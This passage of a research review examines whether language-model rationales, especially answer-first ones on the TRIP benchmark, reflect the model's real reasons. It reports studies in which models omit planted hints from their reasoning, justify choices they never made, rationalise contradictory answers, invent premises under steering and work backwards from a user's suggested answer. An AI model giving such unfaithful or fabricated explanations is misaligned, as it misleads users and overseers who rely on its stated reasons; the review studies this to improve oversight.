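| trash | plate | inedible | edible | inedible |
| plate | plate | edible | edible | inedible |

The copy normally matches the story, so relying on it would not be a fault in itself. But attention to the original sentence would then be a poor guide to where the answer came from. The last column describes a model that has learned to write "inedible" first and "edible" second, as the worked examples do.

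The state before sentence 5 is harder to test. People normally eat edible things, and donuts are normally edible, so the model could give the right answer without reading the sentence. A small effect there would be weak evidence against HAR.

Researchers can also use TRIP to test the model's first decision, by putting the original sentence back into the implausible story and letting the model answer again from the start. The two stories are then identical, so if the model still strongly prefers Story A as the plausible one, the preference must come from something other than their content, such as their order. In that case, the model's original choice may not have depended on the sentence about the trash, even if its rationale did.

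## Behavioural tests of whether a rationale reports the real reason

A model might correctly infer from the sentence about the trash that Mary's donut is inedible, but have chosen Story B for another reason, such as the story's position in the prompt. Researchers can look for such mismatches without examining the inside of the model, by changing the prompt or the model's output and seeing what the model writes next. Most published experiments put the reasoning before the answer, so not all of their results apply to HAR.

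| Test | What the researcher does | Can it test an answer-first rationale? | Order in most of the experiments below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the reasoning | shortens or corrupts it and asks for the answer again | no | explanation first |
| Planting a cue | adds a hint and checks whether the rationale mentions it | yes | explanation first |
| Supplying an answer | gives the model an answer it did not choose and asks for reasons | yes | answer first |
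| Reversing the question | asks whether X is larger than Y, then whether Y is larger than X | yes | explanation first |
| Asking what would change the answer | has the model edit the question, then tries the edit | yes | answer first |

### Editing the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether written reasoning affects the answer. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions, cut its reasoning off after each sentence, and made it answer from what was left. They also inserted mistakes and let the model continue from there. In one algebra question, 30% of a fictional population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%,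 so it was clearly using its written steps.

The reasoning changed the final answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on the algebra questions. Without any reasoning, the model got 82% to 96% of the science questions right but only 28% of the algebra questions, so it seems to have relied on the reasoning mainly where it needed it.

This test does not work for HAR's choice of story, because the model writes "Story B" before the rationale, so editing the rationale cannot change that choice. A researcher could edit a middle step instead, such as by replacing sentences 4 and 5 with 2 and 5, to see whether the physical states change. That would show whether the parts of the rationale depend on one another, but not why the model chose Story B.

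### Planting a cue

Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that suggesting an answer could change a model's answers without its reasoning mentioning the suggestion. To test for this, researchers ask each question with and without a cue, such as a sentence giving a professor's opinion, and keep the cases where the answer switches to the one the cue suggests. They then know one real cause of the answer and can check whether the rationale mentions it. Chen and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models in 2025.

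The test suits HAR, since a rationale written after the answer can mention a cue just as easily as one written before it. But HAR's usual output has no place to mention a cue. The model fills in a story, two sentences and some physical states, so it would fail the test even if it could have identified the cue. A fair test would also have to ask for a free-text explanation.

The word-insertion experiments by Siegel and colleagues are a small version of the cue test and cover both orders. Their larger follow-up, *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, covers 75 models. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B had to decide whether a text about a man sweeping the ground implied that he was outdoors. At first it was 99.8% confident that the text left this open. With "grayish" added before "building", it was 93.8% confident that he was outdoors, but its explanation mentioned only the sweeping.

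An explanation that repeats the entire question will mention every inserted word, so counting mentions is not enough. The follow-up compares how often explanations mention words that changed the answer with how often they mention words that did not. If those rates were 60% and 55%, the explanations would give little indication of which words mattered. Larger models did better on this measure within each family.

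The follow-up also gives a reason for caution about common-sense tasks. If a problem has one natural solution, a model trained to give human-sounding reasons may describe its own process correctly by coincidence. In TRIP, the physical conflict is both the explanation a person would give and a good way to find the answer, so HAR's rationales could be accurate on most stories even if the model cannot report its own reasons.

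### Influence and disclosure on commonsense questions

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) report the cue experiment closest to HAR's subject matter. They tested eight models on five sets of multiple-choice questions: CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA (everyday knowledge), MuSR (reasoning about longer texts), LSAT (law-school admission questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They measured whether the reasoning influenced the answer and, separately, whether the reasoning disclosed a planted cue.

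To measure influence, they first compared the model's answer before any reasoning with its final answer. They then tracked its confidence in the final answer $A$ as they added the reasoning steps $r_1, r_2, \dots$ to the question $x$ one at a time:

$$c_i = p(A \mid x, r_1, \dots, r_i)$$

If a model's confidence in its final answer went from 0.90 to 0.91 to 0.93 as it reasoned, the reasoning would have changed little, whereas a rise from 0.30 to 0.40 to 0.95 would mean the reasoning had led the model to its answer.

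| Type of model | Models | Reasoning changed the initial answer | Typical confidence during reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | Qwen2.5-7B and 32B, Llama-8B | 25% | flat, except on hard questions |
| Trained to reason by reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B | 24% | mixed |
| Distilled from a reasoning model | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 32B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 65% | rising, often sharply near the end |

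The distilled models, which learned from the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, depended most on writing out their reasoning. The two reasoning models changed their answers about as rarely as the instruction-tuned ones, but their changes were more likely to correct a mistake. An unchanged answer does not prove that the reasoning had no role, because the model may have considered an alternative and rejected it.

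To measure disclosure, Lewis-Lim and colleagues used two cues, each pointing to a randomly chosen option, X. One was a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is X. The other was a block of metadata before the question, with X in its answer field. GPT-4.1 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged using the cue. Mentioning the cue without acknowledging its use did not count.

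They expected a model's confidence to stay flat during its reasoning when it didn't disclose a cue, because the cue would already have decided the answer. But in two of the distilled models, the reasoning often raised confidence in the cued answer without acknowledging the cue. QwQ-32B sometimes acknowledged the cue on the science questions even though its confidence had been high and stable from the start. Reasoning that shapes an answer can therefore omit an important cause of it, and reasoning that reports the cause may not have shaped the answer.

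This is mildly encouraging for HAR. Its rationale cannot influence the choice of story, but QwQ-32B's outputs show that text with little influence on the answer can still report a real cause. The percentages come from explanation-first prompts, so they do not measure how faithful an answer-first rationale would be. They suggest, though, that an instruction-tuned model would usually give the same answer if asked to answer such questions immediately.

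### Incomplete or unfaithful

A rationale that omits a cue may be incomplete without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a short text cannot describe everything in a model's processing, so it must leave out some causes. They ran the usual cue test on three small models, which failed to acknowledge the cue in at least 80% of cases where it changed their answer. They then looked for signs that the reasoning was incomplete rather than false.

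First, they sampled 128 responses to each question. If $n$ of these followed the hint and $c$ of those acknowledged it, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses acknowledges it is

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over the questions. With 20 responses that followed the hint, of which 2 acknowledged it, the score is 10% for one attempt and about 45% for five. For the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B came close to 90% with 16 attempts, while the other two models stayed below 50%. More attempts hardly helped when the hint was in metadata, or when black squares marked the suggested option.

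Zaman and Srivastava take the rising scores as a sign of incompleteness, and the flat ones as evidence that the measure does not reward every model automatically. But different starting rates could produce both patterns. A model that acknowledges the hint in 13% of attempts on every question would reach 89% over 16 attempts by chance alone, while one that acknowledges it in 0.1% of attempts would stay below 2%. A user who reads only one rationale also gets no benefit from the other 15.

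Their second argument is that reasoning can carry the hint's influence without mentioning it. Let $p(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given question $x$ and reasoning $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the versions with the hint. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = p(x_h, c) - p(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p(x, c_h) - p(x, c)$$

Suppose the probability is 10% with neither change, 40% with only the hint added to the question, and 35% with only the reasoning swapped. The direct effect is then 30 points and the indirect effect is 25. For the professor hint, the indirect effect was positive for all three models on all three question sets, even though the reasoning did not acknowledge the hint.

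That is good evidence that the reasoning affected the answer, but Lewis-Lim and colleagues' results show that reasoning can influence an answer without disclosing the real reason for it. The evidence also doesn't support HAR's rationales, because a rationale written after the story is chosen has zero indirect effect on that choice. Only the general point that rationales can be incomplete applies to HAR.

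How serious an omission is depends on whether the stated reason also affected the model's choice. A researcher could test this on TRIP by adding a cue suggesting that Story B is the implausible one. If the model chose Story B and cited only the donut in the trash, the researcher would remove the donut conflict, the cue, or both, and ask again from the start.

| Conflict and cue | Conflict only | Cue only | A rationale that cites only the conflict is |
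|---|---|---|---|
| Story B | Story B | no preference | accurate about the cue, which had no effect |
| Story B | no preference | no preference | incomplete, because the choice needed both |
| Story B | no preference | Story B | unfaithful, because the cue decided the choice |
| Story B | Story B | Story B | unclear, because either was enough |

The version with neither would show whether the model prefers the second story. The usual cue test omits the cue-only version, so it cannot distinguish the second row from the third.

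Zaman and Srivastava's exact rates are also uncertain, because the model that judged whether reasoning acknowledged the hint had a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. They repeated two of their other tests on cases where the hint's words did not appear, and their conclusions held.

### Cue tests on newer models

Newer models still leave cues out of their rationales, and how often they do so depends heavily on how the cue reaches them. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. One scenario was about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue was information about the user's political leanings, which the model received either in the user's message or from a software tool, and either as a plain summary or as raw material such as emails.

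For all 15 models, the reasoning more often included an explicit decision to tailor the answer to the user when the cue was a plain summary. It also did so more often when the cue came in the user's message than when it came from a tool. This gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

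Some of the undisclosed cases may be harmless. Each question had two sides, and 43% to 58% of answers across all the models took the cued side, so some probably matched the cue by coincidence. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only questions on which the model took no firm position without the cue.

These models all reasoned before answering. If the pattern also holds for answer-first rationales, it is a problem for HAR, because the accidental cues in a benchmark are never stated outright. A model that favours the second story, or the one with fewer exclamation marks, is following the kind of implicit cue that models disclosed least.

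Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, also questioned models after they had answered. The study gave 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, hints that always pointed to a wrong option. The models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of their initial responses, from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Qwen3-235B, which had far fewer trials than the others. These figures include cases where the model ignored the hint, so they are not rates of unfaithfulness. Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints and whether the hints had influenced them, and they confirmed noticing one 99.4% of the time.

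Mehta concludes that models see the hints and choose not to report them. A simpler explanation for their answers to the follow-up question is that the hint was still in the conversation, so a model could find it by rereading the original question. Finding a hint is also easier than knowing whether it affected the answer. When Mehta separately told models in advance to report any hints, they reported hints in 68.2% of questions that contained none. The follow-up also needs to be tested on questions without hints before its 99.4% can count as evidence of self-knowledge. For HAR, the follow-up result still suggests that a specific question after the answer can bring out information that an ordinary rationale omits.

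### Supplying an answer the model did not choose

In Evans and Wason's 1976 experiment, people justified solutions the experimenters had given them. The experiment has a close counterpart for language models. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, first tried a version on 50 people. They chose the better of two AI responses, and the next page sometimes showed the response they had rejected as their choice. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps.

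Wu then asked 15 models to choose between responses and explain their choice, and afterwards told them calmly that they had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. In one case, DeepSeek-V3 called a response unhelpful and repetitive, then praised it as focused and clear after Wu said the model had preferred it.

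The result most relevant to HAR comes from a version in which the model's first turn gave only its choice. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false report 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three other models also became significantly more likely to accept it, while six still rejected it almost every time. HAR's first decision is also a bare choice, so some models may have little to stop them from departing from their original reasons when they justify it.

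An explanation for a choice the model never made cannot report the cause of that choice. Like the 1976 experiment, Wu's test shows that a model can produce such explanations, but not that it misreports its reasons for choices it did make. The test also measures how readily a model goes along with the user. When users correctly reported the model's choice but pressed it to reconsider, the median model switched in 91.4% of cases.

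In a version for TRIP, the researcher could replace the model's choice of story before the model writes its rationale. This would be most useful when the model has chosen wrongly and the researcher substitutes the right story. If the model then produced the right sentences and physical states as often as it does after choosing correctly by itself, a full verifiability score would be no evidence of how the model makes its choice.

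Justifications for a wrong answer sometimes contain a flaw that a reader could spot without knowing where the answer came from. In *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026), models had to write the reasoning behind a student's wrong answer. In one case, the model correctly worked out 18, then changed its calculation without justification to reach 36.

The flaw is harder to see when the model invents evidence, as in the snowballing experiments, where GPT-4 made up a factorisation to support a wrong verdict. *TuringSpace* (2026) found something similar in models solving interactive visual puzzles, even though they were not given a wrong answer. In 58 attempts, a model misread the screen early on but later worked out the correct solution. In 36 of these it went back to its first belief, and in 31 of those it invented an observation. As with some of the snowballed errors, this happened even though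 the model reasoned before giving its final answer.

A model's admission of a mistake can also be misleading. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models tried to identify which answer a teenager had written, then were told the correct choice and explained their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 used words such as "stereotype" in 68 of 114 sessions, far more than any other model. Yet before being told, it was the least accurate of the six and the most confident. Its explanations may have named the right bias, but their fluency did not indicate better judgement.

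### Rationalisation on ordinary questions

Tests that rely on planted cues and false reports could exaggerate how often models misreport their reasons in everyday use, because such inputs are unusual. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) instead asked ordinary comparison questions in both directions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" If X and Y differ in size, a model that answers "no" to both has contradicted itself.

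In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether India's Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. Asked the reverse, it again answered no, arguing that places on different continents cannot be compared in this way. Each argument looks reasonable on its own, but the two are inconsistent.

Arcuschin and colleagues used 4,834 such pairs and sampled ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" on that kind of question, and the errors went in that direction.

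| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The lowest figure represents only two pairs. When the researchers drew more samples from the eight models with the lowest rates, about 76% of the unfaithful pairs still met the criteria. However, the test detects only rationalisation that produces contradictory answers, so a model that answers both questions correctly for a reason it doesn't mention will pass.

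The contradictions could instead arise because changing the word order leads the model to recall different facts, which then determine the answer in the way the reasoning describes. Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalisation is more likely, partly because the errors consistently lean one way, but they have not ruled out the recall explanation.

All of these prompts put the reasoning first, so the percentages do not apply to HAR, but the method still does. It would be easy to use on TRIP by swapping the order of the two stories. If a model chose whichever story came second and gave a physical justification each time, position would explain its choices better than the justifications would. This is a realistic worry because the order of two pictures strongly affected Qwen's answers in the caption-matching test.

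Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied how a model's initial leaning affects the reasoning that follows. They used three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, mostly on commonsense questions. They measured the strength of each model's belief before reasoning by how unevenly it spread its probability over the answer options. A 50–50 split between two options counts as a weak belief and a 90–10 split as a much stronger one.

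In the main analysis, of Mistral-7B on CommonsenseQA, stronger beliefs went with shorter reasoning, fewer arguments against the other options and more support for the first answer. When the model was confidently wrong, reasoning seldom corrected it. These are correlations, and some have an innocent explanation, since an obvious question needs less discussion. Still, they suggest that when a model explains before answering a commonsense question, its explanation often partly defends an answer it already favoured. In that respect, HAR and ordinary chain of thought may differ less than the order of the text implies.

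For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts read over 1,000 chains of thought and labelled the unfaithful ones. They labelled 23% of the chains with correct answers and 52% of those with wrong answers as unfaithful, and attributed about 42% of the unfaithful chains to post-hoc reasoning. But the experts could see only the text and judged it by signs such as skipped steps, so their labels may measure coherence more than process faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against relying on human judgement in this way.

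### Asking what would change the answer

Researchers can also test a rationale by checking whether it helps an observer predict the model's other answers. Mayne and colleagues judged explanations this way, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the same idea to both chains of thought and justifications written after the answer.

In a more direct version, the model proposes the test. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models judge a text, for instance whether a review was positive, and then edit it as little as possible so that their own judgement would change. An edit counts as faithful if the model gives a different answer to the new text.

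This test fits HAR well because the answer comes first. After choosing Story B, the model could name the smallest change that would make it judge the story plausible, such as putting the donut on a plate. The researcher would then make that change and ask again in a new conversation.

A model can make a successful edit without self-knowledge. Putting the donut on a plate removes the conflict, so any competent model should stop calling Story B implausible, whatever led to its first choice. The test is more informative when the model has chosen wrongly or followed a planted cue, because general knowledge about donuts is then not enough to predict what it will do. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a way to train models for self-knowledge, by teaching them to explain their behaviour together with the experiments that demonstrate its causes.

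## Evidence from a model's internal activity

In behavioural tests, researchers infer a model's reasons from what it writes. Researchers who can run the model themselves can also measure its internal activity to check whether the answer was present before the model wrote the reasoning that appears to lead to it. On easy questions, the answer was often already present, even when the model wrote its explanation first.

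### Predicting the answer before any reasoning

An activation is the vector that represents a token at a given layer. A linear probe is a simple formula that uses the numbers in an activation to predict something, such as whether the model will eventually answer yes or no.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built probes for five small models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They used four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a statement follows from a short logic puzzle.

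Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and they recorded the activation at the colon, before the model had written any reasoning. They then let the model reason and answer, and sorted the recorded activations by the answer that followed. The probe is the difference between the two averages, and a new activation $x$ gets a score for how closely it points in that direction:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}, \qquad s(x) = \frac{x \cdot w}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}$$

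Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) before a yes and (1, 2) before a no. Then $w$ is (2, −1). A new activation of (2, 0) scores 0.89, which suggests a yes, and one of (0, 2) scores −0.45, which suggests a no.

They measured the probes by AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random question the model will answer with yes than to a random question it will answer with no. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. If three yes questions score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two no questions score 0.5 and 0.1, the yes question scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

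The accuracy figures below are averages over the five models, and the last column gives the range across them.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) | AUC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78.4 | 79.6 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Social acceptability | 85.8 | 85.6 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Sports | 72.2 | 81.5 | 0.81–0.96 |
| Logical deduction | 68.6 | 78.2 | 0.69–0.88 |

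The AUC was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. The probes also predicted the models' mistakes. The smaller Gemma model got 77.2% of the anachronism questions right, but its probe had an AUC of 0.997. A probe that detected only the correct answer could not have reached that AUC.

Cox and colleagues think the probes did worse on logical deduction because the models work out those answers while they write. The averages fit this explanation, but some individual results do not. Reasoning helped almost as much on the sports questions, where the probes did much better. The larger Gemma model gained 24 points from reasoning on logical deduction, the most of any model, yet the probe AUC on that task was also highest for this model.

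The researchers also took 50 correct answers for each model and task, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, and made the model answer again. On logical deduction, at most 20% of the answers changed. A probe might therefore find no readable answer at the colon even when the model would give the same answer if made to respond immediately, so a weak probe result doesn't prove that the model needed its written steps.

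### What a probe may be picking up

A successful probe can also mislead. Just before a model writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to write it, whether or not that name is the model's final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers. They looked at the token just before the model first mentioned a wrong candidate, when it had not yet mentioned the right one. With Qwen3.5-4B, a probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time, but a separate probe identified the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing.

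The result was reversed for Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions. The final answer was much easier to read from the model's internal activity than the next option the model would mention, and it was readable before any option had appeared in the reasoning. The two experiments used different tasks, models and types of probe, so Han and colleagues could not identify the cause of the reversal.

This problem is probably small for the probes at the colon, because the models usually discussed the question before giving a verdict. It would be serious for HAR, because a probe placed just before the model writes "Story B" would succeed almost by definition.

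### Pushing the answer the other way

A probe might pick up something that goes along with the answer without affecting it. To test for this, Cox and colleagues used activation steering, which changes the activations while the model is writing. At every new token they added a multiple of the probe's direction:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha w$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards yes and a negative one towards no. They applied this push on questions the model had answered correctly and counted how often the answer flipped. As a control, they pushed equally hard in a random direction at right angles to $w$.

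Pushing along the probe's direction flipped more answers than pushing along the random direction in every case, most clearly in the two largest models. But the random pushes also flipped many answers, levelling off at around 50%, as we would expect if a strong push in any direction damages the model until it guesses.

One model correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi to be implausible. When pushed towards yes, it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. This is called confabulation, where the model invents a false premise and the conclusion follows from it. Another model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. This is called non-entailment, because the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow.

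Many of the flipped answers came with reasoning that had both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow. In a random sample of 200 cases, GPT-5-mini labelled 108 as having both faults, 47 as confabulation (only a false premise), 40 as non-entailment (only a conclusion that did not follow) and five as sound. It gave the same label on a second reading in 81.5% of cases. The pattern in the Messi example is therefore real but not typical.

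The experiment also does not show how steering changed the answers. Because steering continued while the model wrote its reasoning and final answer, it may have changed an early decision that the model then justified, or it may have acted directly on the reasoning or the final answer. Stopping the steering before the final answer would help to separate these possibilities, and Cox and colleagues leave that to future work.

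### Reasoning models

The same method worked poorly on GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model tested. The probes performed well only on the anachronism task, and steering changed barely more answers than the random control. The researchers suggest that training a model to reason makes its answers depend more on what it writes.

Other experiments on reasoning models do find early decisions. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would use a software tool, such as a search function, before it had written any reasoning. The AUC was above 0.9 for both of their main models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests. Some of this is unsurprising, since a few prompts may offer no tool at all. But at the strongest setting, steering the model flipped 11% to 79% of the decisions, depending on the model and the requests, while steering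 with a direction from an unrelated task flipped none.

In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model said it could not play music. With steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. Two language models judged the reasoning in cases where steering had made Qwen use a tool. On one set of requests, they agreed about 58 such cases, and in 53 of these they found that the reasoning relied mainly on invented facts, settings or user wishes. Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered throughout the reasoning, so their results have the same ambiguity.

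Question difficulty seems to matter more than the type of model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. As each model reasoned, they used a probe to predict its final answer from its activations, and a separate language model, the monitor, to infer from the text alone which answer the reasoning model had reached. They tested the models on general-knowledge questions from MMLU and harder, graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond.

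On MMLU, the probe could often predict the answer near the start, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, both began near chance and improved together. The gap can be measured by the difference in how fast the two accuracies rose. A difference near zero means that the written reasoning kept pace with the model's internal progress. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its written reasoning lagged somewhat even on the harder questions.

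Which questions are easy depends on the model. Among DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller distilled versions, the largest model's answers to MMLU questions could be read from its internal activity earliest. Stronger models may therefore write more of their reasoning after settling on an answer, at least on questions of the same difficulty.

Some of the reasoning was genuine, however. Models backtracked or had sudden realisations almost only in responses where the probe also recorded a large change of answer or confidence. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) likewise found that reasoning models often move from passing guesses to a stable answer in a single step. Later steps barely changed the answer's probability, but earlier ones may well have mattered.

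### Detecting the influence of a hint

An early answer could have a good cause or a bad one. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) planted hints to test for a known bad cause. They gave three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, algebra, school science and everyday matters. As in the behavioural cue tests, they asked each question with and without a hint. A response counted as motivated if the model switched to the hinted option, and as aligned if it would have chosen that option anyway.

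The hint was an expert's opinion, a label in the question's metadata, or an earlier turn in which the model appeared to have already given the answer. For the first two kinds of hint, the researchers kept only responses whose reasoning did not mention it. The false earlier answer caused the most switches. That setup is close to HAR's because the model had to explain an answer already in its context, but here it could still reject that answer at the end.

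Before a model wrote anything, probes could distinguish motivated responses from all others with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82. In the narrower task of telling motivated responses from aligned ones, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano after reading the whole response. Probes at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, though only slightly for one of the models. GPT-5-nano is a small model, so a stronger model might do better when reading the responses.

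Mirtaheri and Belkin also tracked whether a probe could identify the option the hint suggested. In one layer of Qwen3-8B, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell in the middle to near the 25% expected from guessing, and rose to 95% near the end. The model seems to return to the hint when it is about to answer, without mentioning it.

These probes relied on labelled examples of a hint that the researchers had planted, and it is unclear whether they would detect subtler influences. For example, if a model prefers whichever TRIP story comes second, researchers have no labelled examples of that preference until they suspect it and test for it.

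### Tracing how the model reached its answer

A probe can detect an early answer but can't show how the model reached it. Researchers at Anthropic tried to trace those steps in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). They built a more readable approximation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features in place of its neurons. Each feature is active only occasionally, and many represent a recognisable concept, such as Texas or numbers ending in 5. The researchers mapped how the features influenced one another on a given prompt, then suppressed some of them in the real model to check whether its output changed as the map predicted.

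Researchers asked Claude to add 36 and 59. One group of its internal features estimated the sum at about 92, and another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers then asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

This is an answer-first explanation, because Claude had already answered "95" in a single word. It is coherent, uses the digits in the question, and describes a method that would give the right answer. It is partly accurate, since Claude did combine the 6 with the 9, but it leaves out the rough estimate and includes a carrying step that the researchers did not find. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that models learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in their training text, and learn to do arithmetic through a separate process.

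Claude's written working also differed from its internal computation when the working came before the answer. In another prompt, a user asked Claude to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and said they had got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4, but the tracing indicated that it had found 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning changed to reach the new one. When the problem needed the square root of 64, which Claude could calculate, it gave the root as 8 whatever the user suggested.

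These are selected examples, so they show that such mismatches happen but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then captures only part of what the model does. The method also cannot explain why Claude paid attention to the user's answer.

### When models describe themselves accurately

Models can also report real causes of their decisions. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Each character had random preferences, such as a strong liking for low ceilings and a mild dislike of natural light. The training examples showed the models each character's choices without stating the preferences behind them.

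The researchers then used new choices to estimate how much weight the models gave each factor, and separately asked the models to state those weights. The stated weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Without this training, the models could not guess the weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01), so common sense does not explain the result. The models also could not have inferred the weights by rereading their choices, because those were in separate conversations.

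Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75. It also helped with preferences that the researchers had not instilled, raising the correlation for GPT-4o from 0.46 to 0.71. The highest correlation they know of for people is about 0.80.

Plunkett and colleagues avoid calling this introspection. Learning a preference from examples may also teach a model to describe it, without the model examining its own processing. The models also reported general preferences, whereas a rationale has to explain a particular answer. A model could correctly report that it gives weight to ceiling height and still give the wrong reason for choosing a particular flat.

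Mayne and colleagues tested explanations of particular answers and found that a model's own explanations helped observers predict its behaviour better than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks. The benefit was moderate, though, with the explanations removing between 11% and 37% of the observers' errors, depending on the model.

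One of the misleading explanations the researchers found came from GPT-5.2. In a moral dilemma, it let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women. Its stated reason was that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. But when the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

Smaller models may have little of this ability without training. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), when small models were given worked examples but not trained to explain themselves, only 14% to 18% of their explanations matched their behaviour. Training raised that share considerably. The models in the original HAR experiments had no such training.

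### How much the order matters

Like confidence measured during reasoning, the probes suggest that on easy questions, even an explanation written before the answer often justifies a decision the model has already made. HAR only makes that early decision visible, so on these questions answering first and explaining first differ less than they appear to.

An explanation that comes before the final answer can still overturn a model's early answer, for better or worse, which it can't do under HAR. Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with a version containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer. On anachronisms, where the models hardly needed to reason, 52% to 78% of answers changed.

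Whether a model explains first or answers first matters more when it can solve the problem only by writing out the steps, as may have been true of the prompted models on Tiered-ProPara. But a model that explains first may still not reason honestly on a hard problem. Claude could not calculate the cosine, so it worked backwards from the user's answer. Written steps are most likely to matter on problems that the model cannot answer at once but can solve step by step.

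It is unclear whether a model asked to explain first on TRIP has already chosen its answer. Adding explanations raised InstructGPT's accuracy by only about four points, which suggests that it usually had an answer without them, though often an unreliable one. A researcher could test this on an open model by training a probe at the end of the prompt to predict which story the model will call implausible. The test would be run once with HAR's prompt and once with a prompt that asks for the physical states first. If the probe did equally well in both cases, the model would usually be choosing early even when it explained first.

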